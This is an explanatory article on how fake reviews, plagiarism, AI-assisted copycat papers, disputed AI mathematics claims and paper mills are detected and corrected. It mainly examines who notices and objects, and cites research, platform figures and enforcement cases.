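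Researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimated that a hotel next door to one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. The researchers inferred the fakes from a pattern and couldn't identify any particular one.

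*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examined about 316,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants in the Boston area, 16% of which Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more filtered five-star reviews, as did independent restaurants compared with chains. Restaurants with many similar competitors nearby had more filtered negative reviews. These results depend on how well Yelp's filter identifies fake reviews, but businesses that Yelp's undercover operations had caught buying reviews showed similar patterns.

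In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) directly observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, which the researchers found by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 they counted about 23 groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, though many people and posts appeared in more than one group. When Facebook deleted groups, new ones soon replaced them.

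A recruit found the product by searching Amazon for keywords, so the seller never had to send a link. She bought it, waited about ten days, posted a five-star review with photographs, and got her money back through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase" because she had bought the product.

The researchers calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of a fake review. For a product that sells for $25 in a category where Amazon keeps 8% of the price, the seller gets $23 from Amazon and refunds the reviewer about $27.40, including sales tax and the PayPal fee. If the product costs $15 to make, he loses about $19.40 on the review. An ordinary sale earns him $8, so he needs 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product cost $20 to make, he would need about eight. Fake reviews therefore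 pay best for products that are cheap to make relative to their price.

The same calculation explains why He and colleagues expected few false attacks in this market. To get a verified one-star review of a rival's product, a seller has to pay for it in full, and the rival keeps the money. Customers put off by the review may go to another competitor. The purchase requirement therefore discourages fake attacks, which have a wronged party, more than fake praise.

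The research assistants followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The number of new reviews per week almost doubled, the average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and average sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Price cuts and advertising at the same time might have caused some of the increase. To separate the effects, the researchers used a week in March 2020 when Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. The 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then got little benefit, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the other products' rank improved by about 16%.

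Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample. Half of these deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so most sellers had finished before Amazon acted. The 43% includes honest reviews as well as fake ones and excludes any that Amazon blocked before publication, so it isn't the share of fakes that Amazon caught.

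Buyers corrected some of the damage. After the recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose, and for products on Amazon for less than 60 days it passed 20% within two months. These buyers could see that the product was poor, but probably not that the seller had paid for reviews, so they lowered the average rating without challenging the false reviews. The products kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months, which suggests that Amazon did not penalise them in its search ranking.

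### How many removals start with a complaint

Review sites now find most of the fake reviews they remove without waiting for objections. Trustpilot, a Danish company whose site covers businesses of all kinds, publishes enough figures to track the change. The table uses reports in DIGIT for 2020, 9Colonne's *Trustpilot AI powered software scores major win against fake reviews* for 2024 and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) for 2025. The last column includes both removals prompted by complaints and fakes that staff found themselves.

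| Trustpilot | Reviews submitted | Removed | Share of submissions | Removed by software | All other removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39 million | 2.2 million | 5.7% | about 70% | about 650,000 |
| 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% | 90% | about 450,000 |
| 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | over 90% | under 780,000 |

The comparison is approximate because the 2020 row includes reviews that were fake or harmful, while the later rows include only fakes. Still, complaints account for at most about a tenth of recent removals.

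On Tripadvisor, disputes account for a smaller share of removals. The company removed 28% of the 244,000 disputed reviews, or about 68,000. It removed 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, according to Loyalty360's *Tripadvisor’s Unveils Findings From Its 2025 Transparency Report*, so disputes led to about one removal in 40. The true share may be lower, because some disputed reviews were probably removed for breaking other rules, such as the ban on abusive language. Human judgement still matters on the site, because software rejected only 7% of submissions outright and sent another 5% to staff, who handled 4.2 million reviews over the year.

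Most complaints about reviews come from businesses that dislike what the reviews say about them. In 2024 businesses flagged 601,000 reviews on Trustpilot and consumers flagged 92,000, or about one review in 660, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. A business has no reason to flag false praise of itself, so almost all correction of false praise has to come from inspection.

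Review platforms can afford inspection because reviews arrive in one place and software can read them all. Trustpilot screens every review before it appears, and 9Colonne puts the company's spending at more than $50 million, or about 80 cents for each review submitted in 2024.

Platforms can report only what they catch. If a fake gets past the software and nobody complains, it stays on the site and counts as genuine. The rise from 4.5 million removals to 7.8 million could therefore mean more fakes, better software or both. Amazon has said it blocked over 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, and Google has said it blocked or removed over 240 million reviews that broke its rules, but neither total shows how many got through.

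Outsiders can test the filters by buying reviews. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the British consumer group Which? describes setting up a fake business on Google and paying brokers to praise it. The bought reviews appeared even though Google told the group that it scans every review before publication. Trustpilot reviews from a broker went up more slowly. These purchases show that the filters can fail, but there are too few of them to estimate how often they do.

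### AI-written reviews

Estimates of the share of reviews written by AI are low so far. Tripadvisor removed more than 200,000 AI-written reviews in 2024, under 1% of the roughly 31 million reviews it received. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, checked about 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products on Amazon and classed 3% as AI-written. About 93% of those carried the "verified purchase" label. Their authors may have been real customers who asked a chatbot to write up their opinion, or paid recruits who used one to finish faster, and the label doesn't show which.

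Readers are poor at spotting AI-generated reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. They were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Language models given the same task did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe fake negative ones, so a fake negative review may do more harm than a fake positive one.

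Specialised software detects AI-written text much better than a general language model does. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on several kinds of writing, including product reviews. Pangram's detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of under 50 words. It was the only one to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text. The free detector did far worse. These results may not hold for newer models or for cheats who test their text against the detector first.

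Trustpilot received about 62 million reviews in 2025 that it did not remove as fake. If people had written all of them, an AI-text detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 310,000. Even a correct result doesn't show whether a diner ate the meal she describes. To check that, a review site needs evidence such as a booking or a payment.

Some shoppers now ask a chatbot to recommend a product and read its summary of the reviews instead of the reviews themselves. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports Trustpilot research on how this makes reviews commercially important beyond review sites. In a survey by Trustpilot, which has an interest in the result, 84% of EU respondents said they would trust AI shopping summaries based on independent reviews. If shoppers rely on such summaries, fewer of them will see the repeated phrases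 or odd profiles that might have made them suspicious.

### Reviewers who do not exist

In the past, fake testimonials could accidentally create a wronged party. A dentist who invented a patient called Linda might illustrate her testimonial with a photograph copied from a stranger's social media page. A cousin might recognise the stranger, or a journalist might find the original with a reverse image search. The stranger could then demand that the dentist take the photograph down, and the discovery would expose the testimonial as false. A stolen name or a review copied from another website carried the same risk.

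An image generator can give a fake reviewer a face that belongs to no real person, and a language model can invent her name, home town and writing style. A reverse image search finds no original photo. The testimonial becomes counterparty-free content, because there is no longer a real person who could recognise her own picture and object.

A seller who uses AI to fake reviews also needs fewer accomplices. Every recruit in the Facebook groups knew what the seller had paid for and could have reported him. An actor in a video testimonial knows that he never used the product and may later say so, but if software generated the customer, no actor can reveal the fraud. Irish regulators warn about websites that pose as local shops and use AI-generated product pictures and fake customer video testimonials, according to NewsIreland.EU.

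An invented reviewer still has to use an account, and the account's activity can be traced. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews*, one of the researchers behind the Amazon study described a method that ignores what reviews say. Sellers have to buy their fakes from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers appear repeatedly on products that otherwise have little in common. By mapping which accounts had reviewed which products, the researchers could identify review buyers with high accuracy. Trustpilot's software looks for similar patterns.

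The method works because willing reviewers are scarce. If a cheat can create a new reviewer for every review, the overlap disappears, though shared devices, payment cards or timing may still expose him. Requiring a purchase would make each invented reviewer more expensive, since the cheat would need a card and a delivery address, but it would not stop people who are paid to buy. In the Amazon study, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted were verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept.

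### The US rule and the UK law

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule took effect in October 2024. It bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones attributed to customers who don't exist, and reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, so a seller who knowingly bought 100 fake reviews could in principle owe $5.3 million. The rule doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting other people's reviews, and it gives competitors and buyers no right to sue.

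The penalty is large enough to deter cheats if they expect to face it. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent its first warning letters under the rule, to ten companies that it didn't name. By then it had alleged a violation in one lawsuit, against Growth Cave, and that suit mainly concerned false claims about earnings, according to DLA Piper (2025). According to Kelley Drye's *FTC warns companies of potential violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025), the FTC based the allegations in the letters on consumer complaints and information that the companies provided. To that extent, enforcement still depends on somebody noticing a fake and objecting.

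In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing service, of helping subscribers produce false reviews, in some cases tens of thousands each. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The decision leaves responsibility with the people who post the reviews. This protects the makers of general writing tools and means that the FTC has to pursue many small users instead of one supplier.

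The United Kingdom has gone further towards inspection. The law firm Travers Smith notes that since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned writing or commissioning fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. A site can therefore break the law even if nobody complains. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

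The CMA checked more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and wrote to 54 of them, and 90% made changes, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. In March 2026 it opened five investigations into fake and misleading reviews, bringing its total under the new powers to 14. It is asking whether the funeral company Dignity told its staff to write positive reviews, whether the food company Pasta Evangelists gave undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether the delivery service Just Eat inflated star ratings. The other two concern one-star reviews that may have gone missing from the car sales site Autotrader, where the company Feefo moderated them. All five were still in progress in October, according to Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). The CMA has not concluded that any of the companies broke the law.

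All five cases involve British businesses with real staff and customers whom investigators could question, and records they could examine. Sellers of invented reviews may be much harder to reach. Osborne notes that many of those involved in Canada's fake-review market are outside the country. He and colleagues matched about 70% of the products in their Amazon sample to sellers in US trademark records, and 84% of those sellers were in China.

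## Academic priority and plagiarism

Anyone may use a published theorem or measurement for free, so a discoverer's main reward is recognition, which can lead to jobs, grants and prizes. Scientists presume that the first person to publish a result discovered it. A rival who says she found it earlier has to produce evidence, such as a dated manuscript or a laboratory notebook.

The order of publication is usually easy to establish, because journals print the date they received a paper. Before journals existed, Galileo announced some discoveries as anagrams, which proved when he had made them without telling competitors what he had seen.

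Any reader can write to a journal editor and point out that a result is old or that its author copied it, whereas only the defamed person can sue for defamation. An editor can therefore correct a false claim even if the true discoverer never hears of it, as long as someone else recognises the earlier work and takes the trouble to complain.

### Merton's bystanders

In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why scientists have fought bitterly over who was first. He doubted that vanity was the main cause, because discoverers often stayed out of the fight while friends, compatriots and fairly detached colleagues took it up for them. When the young Michael Faraday published his work on electromagnetic rotation in 1821, William Wollaston's friends suggested that Faraday had taken Wollaston's idea. John Couch Adams, who had predicted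 the position of Neptune, was shy and said little while astronomers in several countries argued over whether he or Urbain Le Verrier deserved the credit.

These bystanders had little to gain, so Merton took their indignation as a sign that someone had broken scientists' shared rule of crediting whoever did the work. Scientists also expect modesty of one another, which makes it awkward for discoverers to press their own claims and gives their supporters a reason to speak for them.

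Someone still has to judge the complaint, and Merton described a case in which one party controlled the judging. When Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz disputed who had invented calculus, the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to decide. Newton, the Society's president, packed the committee with his supporters, directed its work and anonymously wrote a preface to its report.

Merton drew his examples from famous discoveries, and disputes over those attract bystanders. He could not count thefts that nobody noticed, and few people will fight over the credit for a minor paper.

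### How copying came to light

Sometimes original authors recognise their own work. In 2016 the American physician Michael Dansinger published an open letter to a scientist who had reviewed Dansinger's manuscript in confidence for a journal and then published it as his own.

Authors rarely notice, though, even when the copying is blatant. Harold Garner's group at a Texas medical school used software to compare abstracts in Medline, a large database of medical papers, and reported in *Science* in 2009 on 212 pairs that looked like plagiarism. The group wrote to the authors and editors, and 93% of the original authors who replied hadn't known about the copy. The letters prompted 83 investigations, which had led to 46 retractions by the time of the report. The 93% may be somewhat too high for plagiarism overall, because the sample left out copies that an author or editor had stopped before publication.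 But it suggests that authors had well under a one in five chance of noticing, at a time when plagiarists left most of the wording intact.

Once software could find copies, publishers began to check manuscripts for copied text before accepting them. Many use iThenticate, which compares a manuscript with a large collection of published text. The editor of a Chinese journal reported in *Nature* in 2010 that such checks had found unoriginal material in 31% of its submissions. These checks detect a copy only if it shares wording with the original.

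### Copycat papers

A language model can reword an entire paper in a few minutes. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues looked for signs that people were using this to publish the same study repeatedly. They posted it on the preprint server medRxiv in September 2025, and a journal published it in December. They examined papers based on NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download. A typical NHANES paper reports a statistical link between an exposure, such as a diet score, and an outcome, such as kidney disease.

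The researchers searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for NHANES studies published between January 2021 and July 2025. After removing comments and papers on a separate Korean survey, they had 13,890. They listed 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, many of which they had already linked to formulaic papers, and found 3,465 papers with a match in the title. They then read the titles and abstracts and kept papers that examined the same exposure and outcome in the same national population, allowing for small differences such as survey years or age range.

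This left 411 papers in 112 journals, on 156 pairings of exposure and outcome. If the first paper on each pairing counts as the original, 255 were repeats. Three pairings had six papers each. One of these, on the link between oxidative balance score and chronic kidney disease, reached six within a single year.

| Year | NHANES papers | Papers in the repeated set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,944 | 3 | 0.2% |
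| 2022 | 2,535 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 5,182 | 198 | 3.8% |

Some of this growth would have happened by chance. If researchers kept choosing topics as before, doubling the number of papers would produce roughly four times as many accidental matches. The set grew more than sixteenfold, so chance probably explains only a small part of the growth. The shares in the table are also likely too low, because the search covered only the listed exposures and outcomes and would have missed better-hidden duplicates.

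To test whether anti-plagiarism software would stop a rewritten paper, three of the researchers each chose a heavily repeated pairing and had a chatbot reword the published work. They changed the group of survey participants and adjusted the numbers to fit, either by hand or by having the model produce new tables. Each paper took about two hours. They then ran the papers through iThenticate.

The overall similarity scores were 26%, 19% and 14%. Publishers advise editors to pay more attention to the overlap with any single source, and regard 1% to 5% as generally harmless. The highest single-source scores were 5%, 4% and 2%, so none of the three papers would have raised an automatic warning. Three papers are too few to estimate how often such rewriting works, and the researchers didn't test human editors, because they never submitted the papers to journals. But in 67 cases a journal failed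 to notice that it had published the same pairing before, though a search of its own titles could have found the repeat. Of these cases, 29 were in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

### What the original author can see

Suppose a doctor publishes a careful NHANES study of sleep and gum disease. A year later, a stranger has a chatbot rewrite it, shifts the survey years and publishes the result. The doctor might well find the new paper, because its title names the same exposure and outcome. But the wording is different and the numbers are slightly different, as she would expect from an honest researcher who had analysed the same public data, so she has no reason to feel wronged.

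Even if a victim suspects copying, she has little to show an editor. In Garner's cases an editor could compare the two texts, but here the second author can reply that anyone may download the survey. Rewriting therefore makes a victim less likely to notice the copying and her objection less likely to succeed.

The 411 papers don't show how often this has happened, because Maupin and colleagues counted repeated studies, which aren't necessarily stolen. In the three pairings whose dates they examined closely, authors often submitted their papers at nearly the same time, before any of them could have read the others in print. A paper mill may have sold one analysis to several customers, or separate researchers may have asked similar software for a topic and received similar answers. In either case, the first author to publish is not a victim.

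Readers are harmed either way. Three of the repeated papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more often depressed. A more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Maupin and colleagues found 30 citations to the three simple papers and two to the thorough one. A doctor who judges by the number of papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion, but she would have no individual grievance to take to a journal.

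The problem may extend beyond one survey. Spick, one of the same researchers, and other colleagues compared the number of papers using 36 health datasets with forecasts based on the years before 2023. They flagged nine datasets, including the UK Biobank, as likely targets, according to the GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026). Their study measured excess papers and didn't look for copying.

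### Borrowed ideas

Software can also take a method from an earlier paper without its user intending to steal anything. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume there might be an unacknowledged source and look for it. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how new such ideas seemed.

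The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. The source papers' authors confirmed the matches. None of the 12 credited its source, and automated plagiarism detectors did not catch them.

The experts were told to look for sources, which probably mattered a great deal, because a reviewer who is only asked whether an idea looks new may not remember the paper it came from. The original authors recognised their work after the experts had found it, but the study doesn't show how many would have noticed unprompted. The study also used models available by early 2025, so the 24% may not hold for current ones, and a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

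### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems and made progress on eleven more. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

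Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved these problems. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post.

Bloom, a third party, objected on behalf of the wronged mathematicians, who had published the solutions. Some of them would have had difficulty objecting themselves. One solution was in a 1961 paper in German by Christian Pommerenke, and mathematicians who published that long ago may have retired or died. Bloom had some stake in the matter, since Weil had relied on a label from his website, but he had no claim to the theorems. He knew the subject well enough to see the mistake at once, and the announcement was prominent enough to reach him. A similar claim in an obscure journal might have stood for years.

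GPT-5 had been useful in finding solutions that specialists had overlooked. The same ability could help a referee check whether a supposedly new theorem has already been published.

OpenAI was more careful with its next big Erdős result, and the people most likely to object saw it before the public did. In May 2026 it announced that its AI had disproved a conjecture nearly 80 years old, and published supporting remarks from Bloom and other mathematicians at the same time, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

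### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The agents proved that the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down under a smooth external force. A few hours before the announcement, a man who believed he had been wronged objected in person.

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working privately on related equations for about a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had key results by 15 August and a computer-checked proof by 22 August. On 3 September Buckmaster contacted an OpenAI mathematician because he had heard that news of their progress had reached the company. He says that OpenAI researcher Sébastien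 Bubeck later suggested leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck gives a different account of their conversations.

OpenAI says that its agents started on 1 September, two days before Buckmaster got in touch, and reached their result on 5 September. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to other research. But OpenAI also says it began because of rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Such a rumour is valuable because competitors can learn from it which problems are worth attacking, but the rules of priority give no credit for it.

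Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved the prize theorem, so OpenAI has priority for that under the usual presumption. The dispute is over whether the company benefited from their unpublished work, including private sessions with its coding tool Codex. Torres (2026) raises this question in *No. 025*. Buckmaster would struggle to prove that it did, because OpenAI holds the records of what its models trained on and what its agents read. Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe that OpenAI's proof about Gromov's soficity conjecture, a question in the theory of infinite groups, drew on their discussions with ChatGPT, but they can't inspect the evidence either.

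Buckmaster also spoke up for others, much like the bystanders in Merton's examples. He attributed the central ideas to two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and suggested that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OPENAI" as its author, so readers can't tell who contributed what. The essay also says that Buckmaster found some of the AI-written drafts in his own project almost unreadable. A mathematician reading a proof like that may not recognise her own idea in it.

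Twenty-five Fields medallists then signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics. Their fame made the complaint hard to ignore, but the question of credit remained unsettled.

### Yang–Mills

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lausson's *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (2026) reported that only five physicists could read the proof at first, including David Gross, a Nobel laureate, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official statement of the problem. A group of nine mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish without delay, according to Lausson's *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (2026).

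The committee accepted the proof in November. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, had already checked its logic. The physicists had to decide whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also examined whether the proof gave fair credit, and concluded that the earlier work it rests on "is not properly credited" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

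In this case third parties raised the issue because they had made it their job to check. Their statement of 25 November didn't name the uncredited authors or mention a complaint from any of them. But a third party can also be a wronged party, since the people best able to spot missing credit will often be the people who are owed it. Jaffe, for example, has worked since the 1960s on showing that quantum field theories exist mathematically, so the earlier work that such a proof needs could include his own.

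Keeping the proof private let the committee publish it with an account of its faults. It also kept other mathematicians from seeing whether the proof used their work, so they couldn't object if it did. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay for checking, but agreed that a group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. They released everything they still held, marked as unassessed, and asked for an open discussion among physicists.

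### Hundreds of papers at once

The Yang–Mills committee could spend weeks working out who deserved credit because it had one famous proof to assess first. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which opposes the company's approach, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

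About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. Lean can find such an error, but as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out in the Navier–Stokes dispute, a verified proof doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

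If a specialist needed only one day per paper to trace the earlier work, checking all 722 would take about three working years. Human authors normally do much of this tracing themselves, because they have spent months reading the papers they build on and expect to meet the people who wrote them.

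## Paper mills and fabricated research

An invented drug trial, unlike a stolen theorem, has no true author who can object. Many invented papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or mass-produced papers and places on their author lists. Everyone who helps make such a paper has a reason to keep quiet.

A paper mill pays a ghostwriter, and the people named as authors buy their places. Sabel and Seifert (2021), in *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology*, describe scientists who sell ghostwriting to customers who urgently need publications, often to get a promotion. All seven mills in a *Nature* analysis advertised author places, and some also sold places on textbooks and patents, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

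Reese Richardson of Northwestern University led a study of paper mill advertisements from March 2020 to April 2026. A place as first author cost between $56 and $5,631, and prices varied widely by region, according to Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56* (2026). The median was close to $800, according to Journal Metrics (2026). *Nature*'s journalists matched titles in the advertisements with 53 published papers. Journals had retracted only five of them. A buyer therefore runs a fairly small risk of losing the paper, and may keep a promotion even after a retraction.

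The journal could complain, since the mill has deceived it. But a journal that rejects a manuscript can lose thousands of dollars in publication fees, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The journal's reviewers are volunteers who usually assume that the research took place.

Any reader can object, but few have both a reason to suspect a particular paper and the time to prove their suspicion. Sleuths, editors and publishers do the investigating instead.

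### Sleuths

Sleuths are volunteers who look for faulty or fraudulent papers. Like the bystanders in Merton's priority disputes, they have not been harmed themselves, but they act for readers in general. Many post what they find on PubPeer, a website opened in 2012 where people can comment anonymously on published papers. In a typical comment, someone points out that the same photograph of cells appears in two papers about different experiments.

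*The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2026), examines 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Before retraction, 58% of them had received comments on PubPeer, whereas Bishop had expected 10% to 20%. Ten commenters, each using a consistent name or pseudonym, had posted the first comment on 27% of the papers.

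A comment posted before a retraction doesn't prove that the commenter caused it, since the journal may already have been investigating. Bishop also left out less-cited papers, which include many mill papers that publishers have retracted in bulk. Even so, if ten people account for a quarter of these corrections, the system depends on a few volunteers who could stop at any time.

Publicity seems to make journals more likely to act on suspicious data. In a 2014 study, *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, Paul Brookes compared papers whose suspicious data people had discussed online with papers that had drawn only private complaints. Journals corrected or retracted the publicly discussed papers about seven times as often. Some of the difference may arise because people prefer to publicise the most blatant cases.

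Publicity also exposes sleuths to lawsuits. In 2023 Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, sued three academics for defamation after their blog, Data Colada, questioned data in her papers. A judge dismissed the defamation claims a year later.

### How fast suspect papers are growing

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares the growth of mill papers with the growth of corrections. The researchers combined experts' lists of probable mill papers, which the experts had found by searching, by hand and with software, for content that supposedly unrelated papers shared. By early 2024 the combined set held 32,786 papers. They also obtained 47,387 retraction records and a list of 105,325 papers with PubPeer comments, and estimated how quickly each annual total was growing.

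A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. The table applies this formula to the doubling times the researchers found.

| | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
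| All papers | 15 years | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold |

If corrections double about every 3.5 years, they grow 1.8-fold in three years while suspect papers grow fourfold. The number of suspect papers per correction therefore rises about 2.2-fold in three years and nearly fivefold in six. To keep that ratio from rising, publishers would need to more than double their rate of retraction every three years, on top of its existing growth.

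The researchers found 29,956 of the suspect papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of them. Extending the trends, the researchers estimated that journals will eventually retract only about 25% of suspected mill papers.

This forecast assumes that publishers carry on much as before. The researchers extended trends from 2020 onwards, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025). Publishers have since retracted papers in much larger batches. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that retractions passed 10,000 in 2023, double the 2020 figure, after the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers. That doubling is only slightly faster than the earlier trend, and it came mostly from Hindawi.

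Richardson and colleagues also warn that their set includes only papers that somebody reported. Sleuths search some fields, such as cancer biology, much harder than others. If more people look for mill papers each year, the set will grow even if the mills' output doesn't. The researchers also accept that fraud may always have been common. There is no agreed definition of a paper mill, and some of the suspect papers may come from groups of academics who trade favours without a business behind them.

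These biases make the 1.5-year doubling time uncertain, but they probably make the 25% estimate too high, because a journal is more likely to retract a paper that an expert has already listed. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that the researchers' statistical model suggests the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number identified. That would be about 3.3 million papers, so the correction rate would be only 1.4% even if all 47,387 retractions had concerned mill papers. The multiplier is very uncertain, and Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, calls working out the exact scale of the problem "nigh-impossible".

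### Editors who help the mills

Correcting errors only when someone objects depends on the impartiality of whoever judges the objection. Richardson and colleagues tested whether editors were impartial at *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They calculated how many later-retracted papers each of its 18,329 editors would have accepted by chance, and did the same for papers with PubPeer comments. They then looked for authors who sent their work unusually often to editors whose actual counts were suspiciously high.

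The analysis identified 45 *PLOS ONE* editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023, mostly sent their submissions to one another. The statistics can't establish what any one editor knew, but a pattern this concentrated is unlikely to be due to chance. The journal's publisher says it has since begun screening papers, authors and editors more thoroughly.

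Some brokers openly promise publication. The Indian company ARDA listed 14 journals on its website in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a database that universities use to decide which publications count, later dropped a third of the journals it covered that were on ARDA's 2020 list, but only 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA replaced the dropped journals with new ones. One journal on its list, which covers HIV care, published a paper about roasting hazelnuts.

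The mills' papers also seem to reach journals in batches. The researchers mapped 2,213 papers that shared images and found that those with the same images tended to appear at about the same time and from the same publishers. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, although two papers can't both be genuine if they present the same photograph as different experiments.

### Who starts a retraction

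Sometimes a paper's own authors ask for its retraction. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) covers 884 retraction notices for medical papers. Authors started the process in 40% of cases, and 31% of the notices didn't say who had. Among the notices that did say, authors started about 59%.

These figures don't cover mill papers, because the researchers excluded fabrication and other gross misconduct. Their sample consists of mistakes, such as a mislabelled cell line or a reversed code for the treatment group. An honest author who discovers such a mistake may want to correct it to protect their reputation. Someone who bought authorship of a paper about an invented trial would have to confess to fraud to get it retracted. Mill papers therefore lack self-reporting by authors, which is one of the main sources of retractions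 for ordinary errors.

### How often journals act on objections

Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, examined 17,244 papers with PubPeer comments. They classed 14,290 as troublesome, meaning commenters had reported errors or misconduct, and found that journals had published a correction, warning or retraction for 21.5% of those. The share was 18.6% for all 17,244 papers, which included some that had drawn praise or ordinary scientific criticism.

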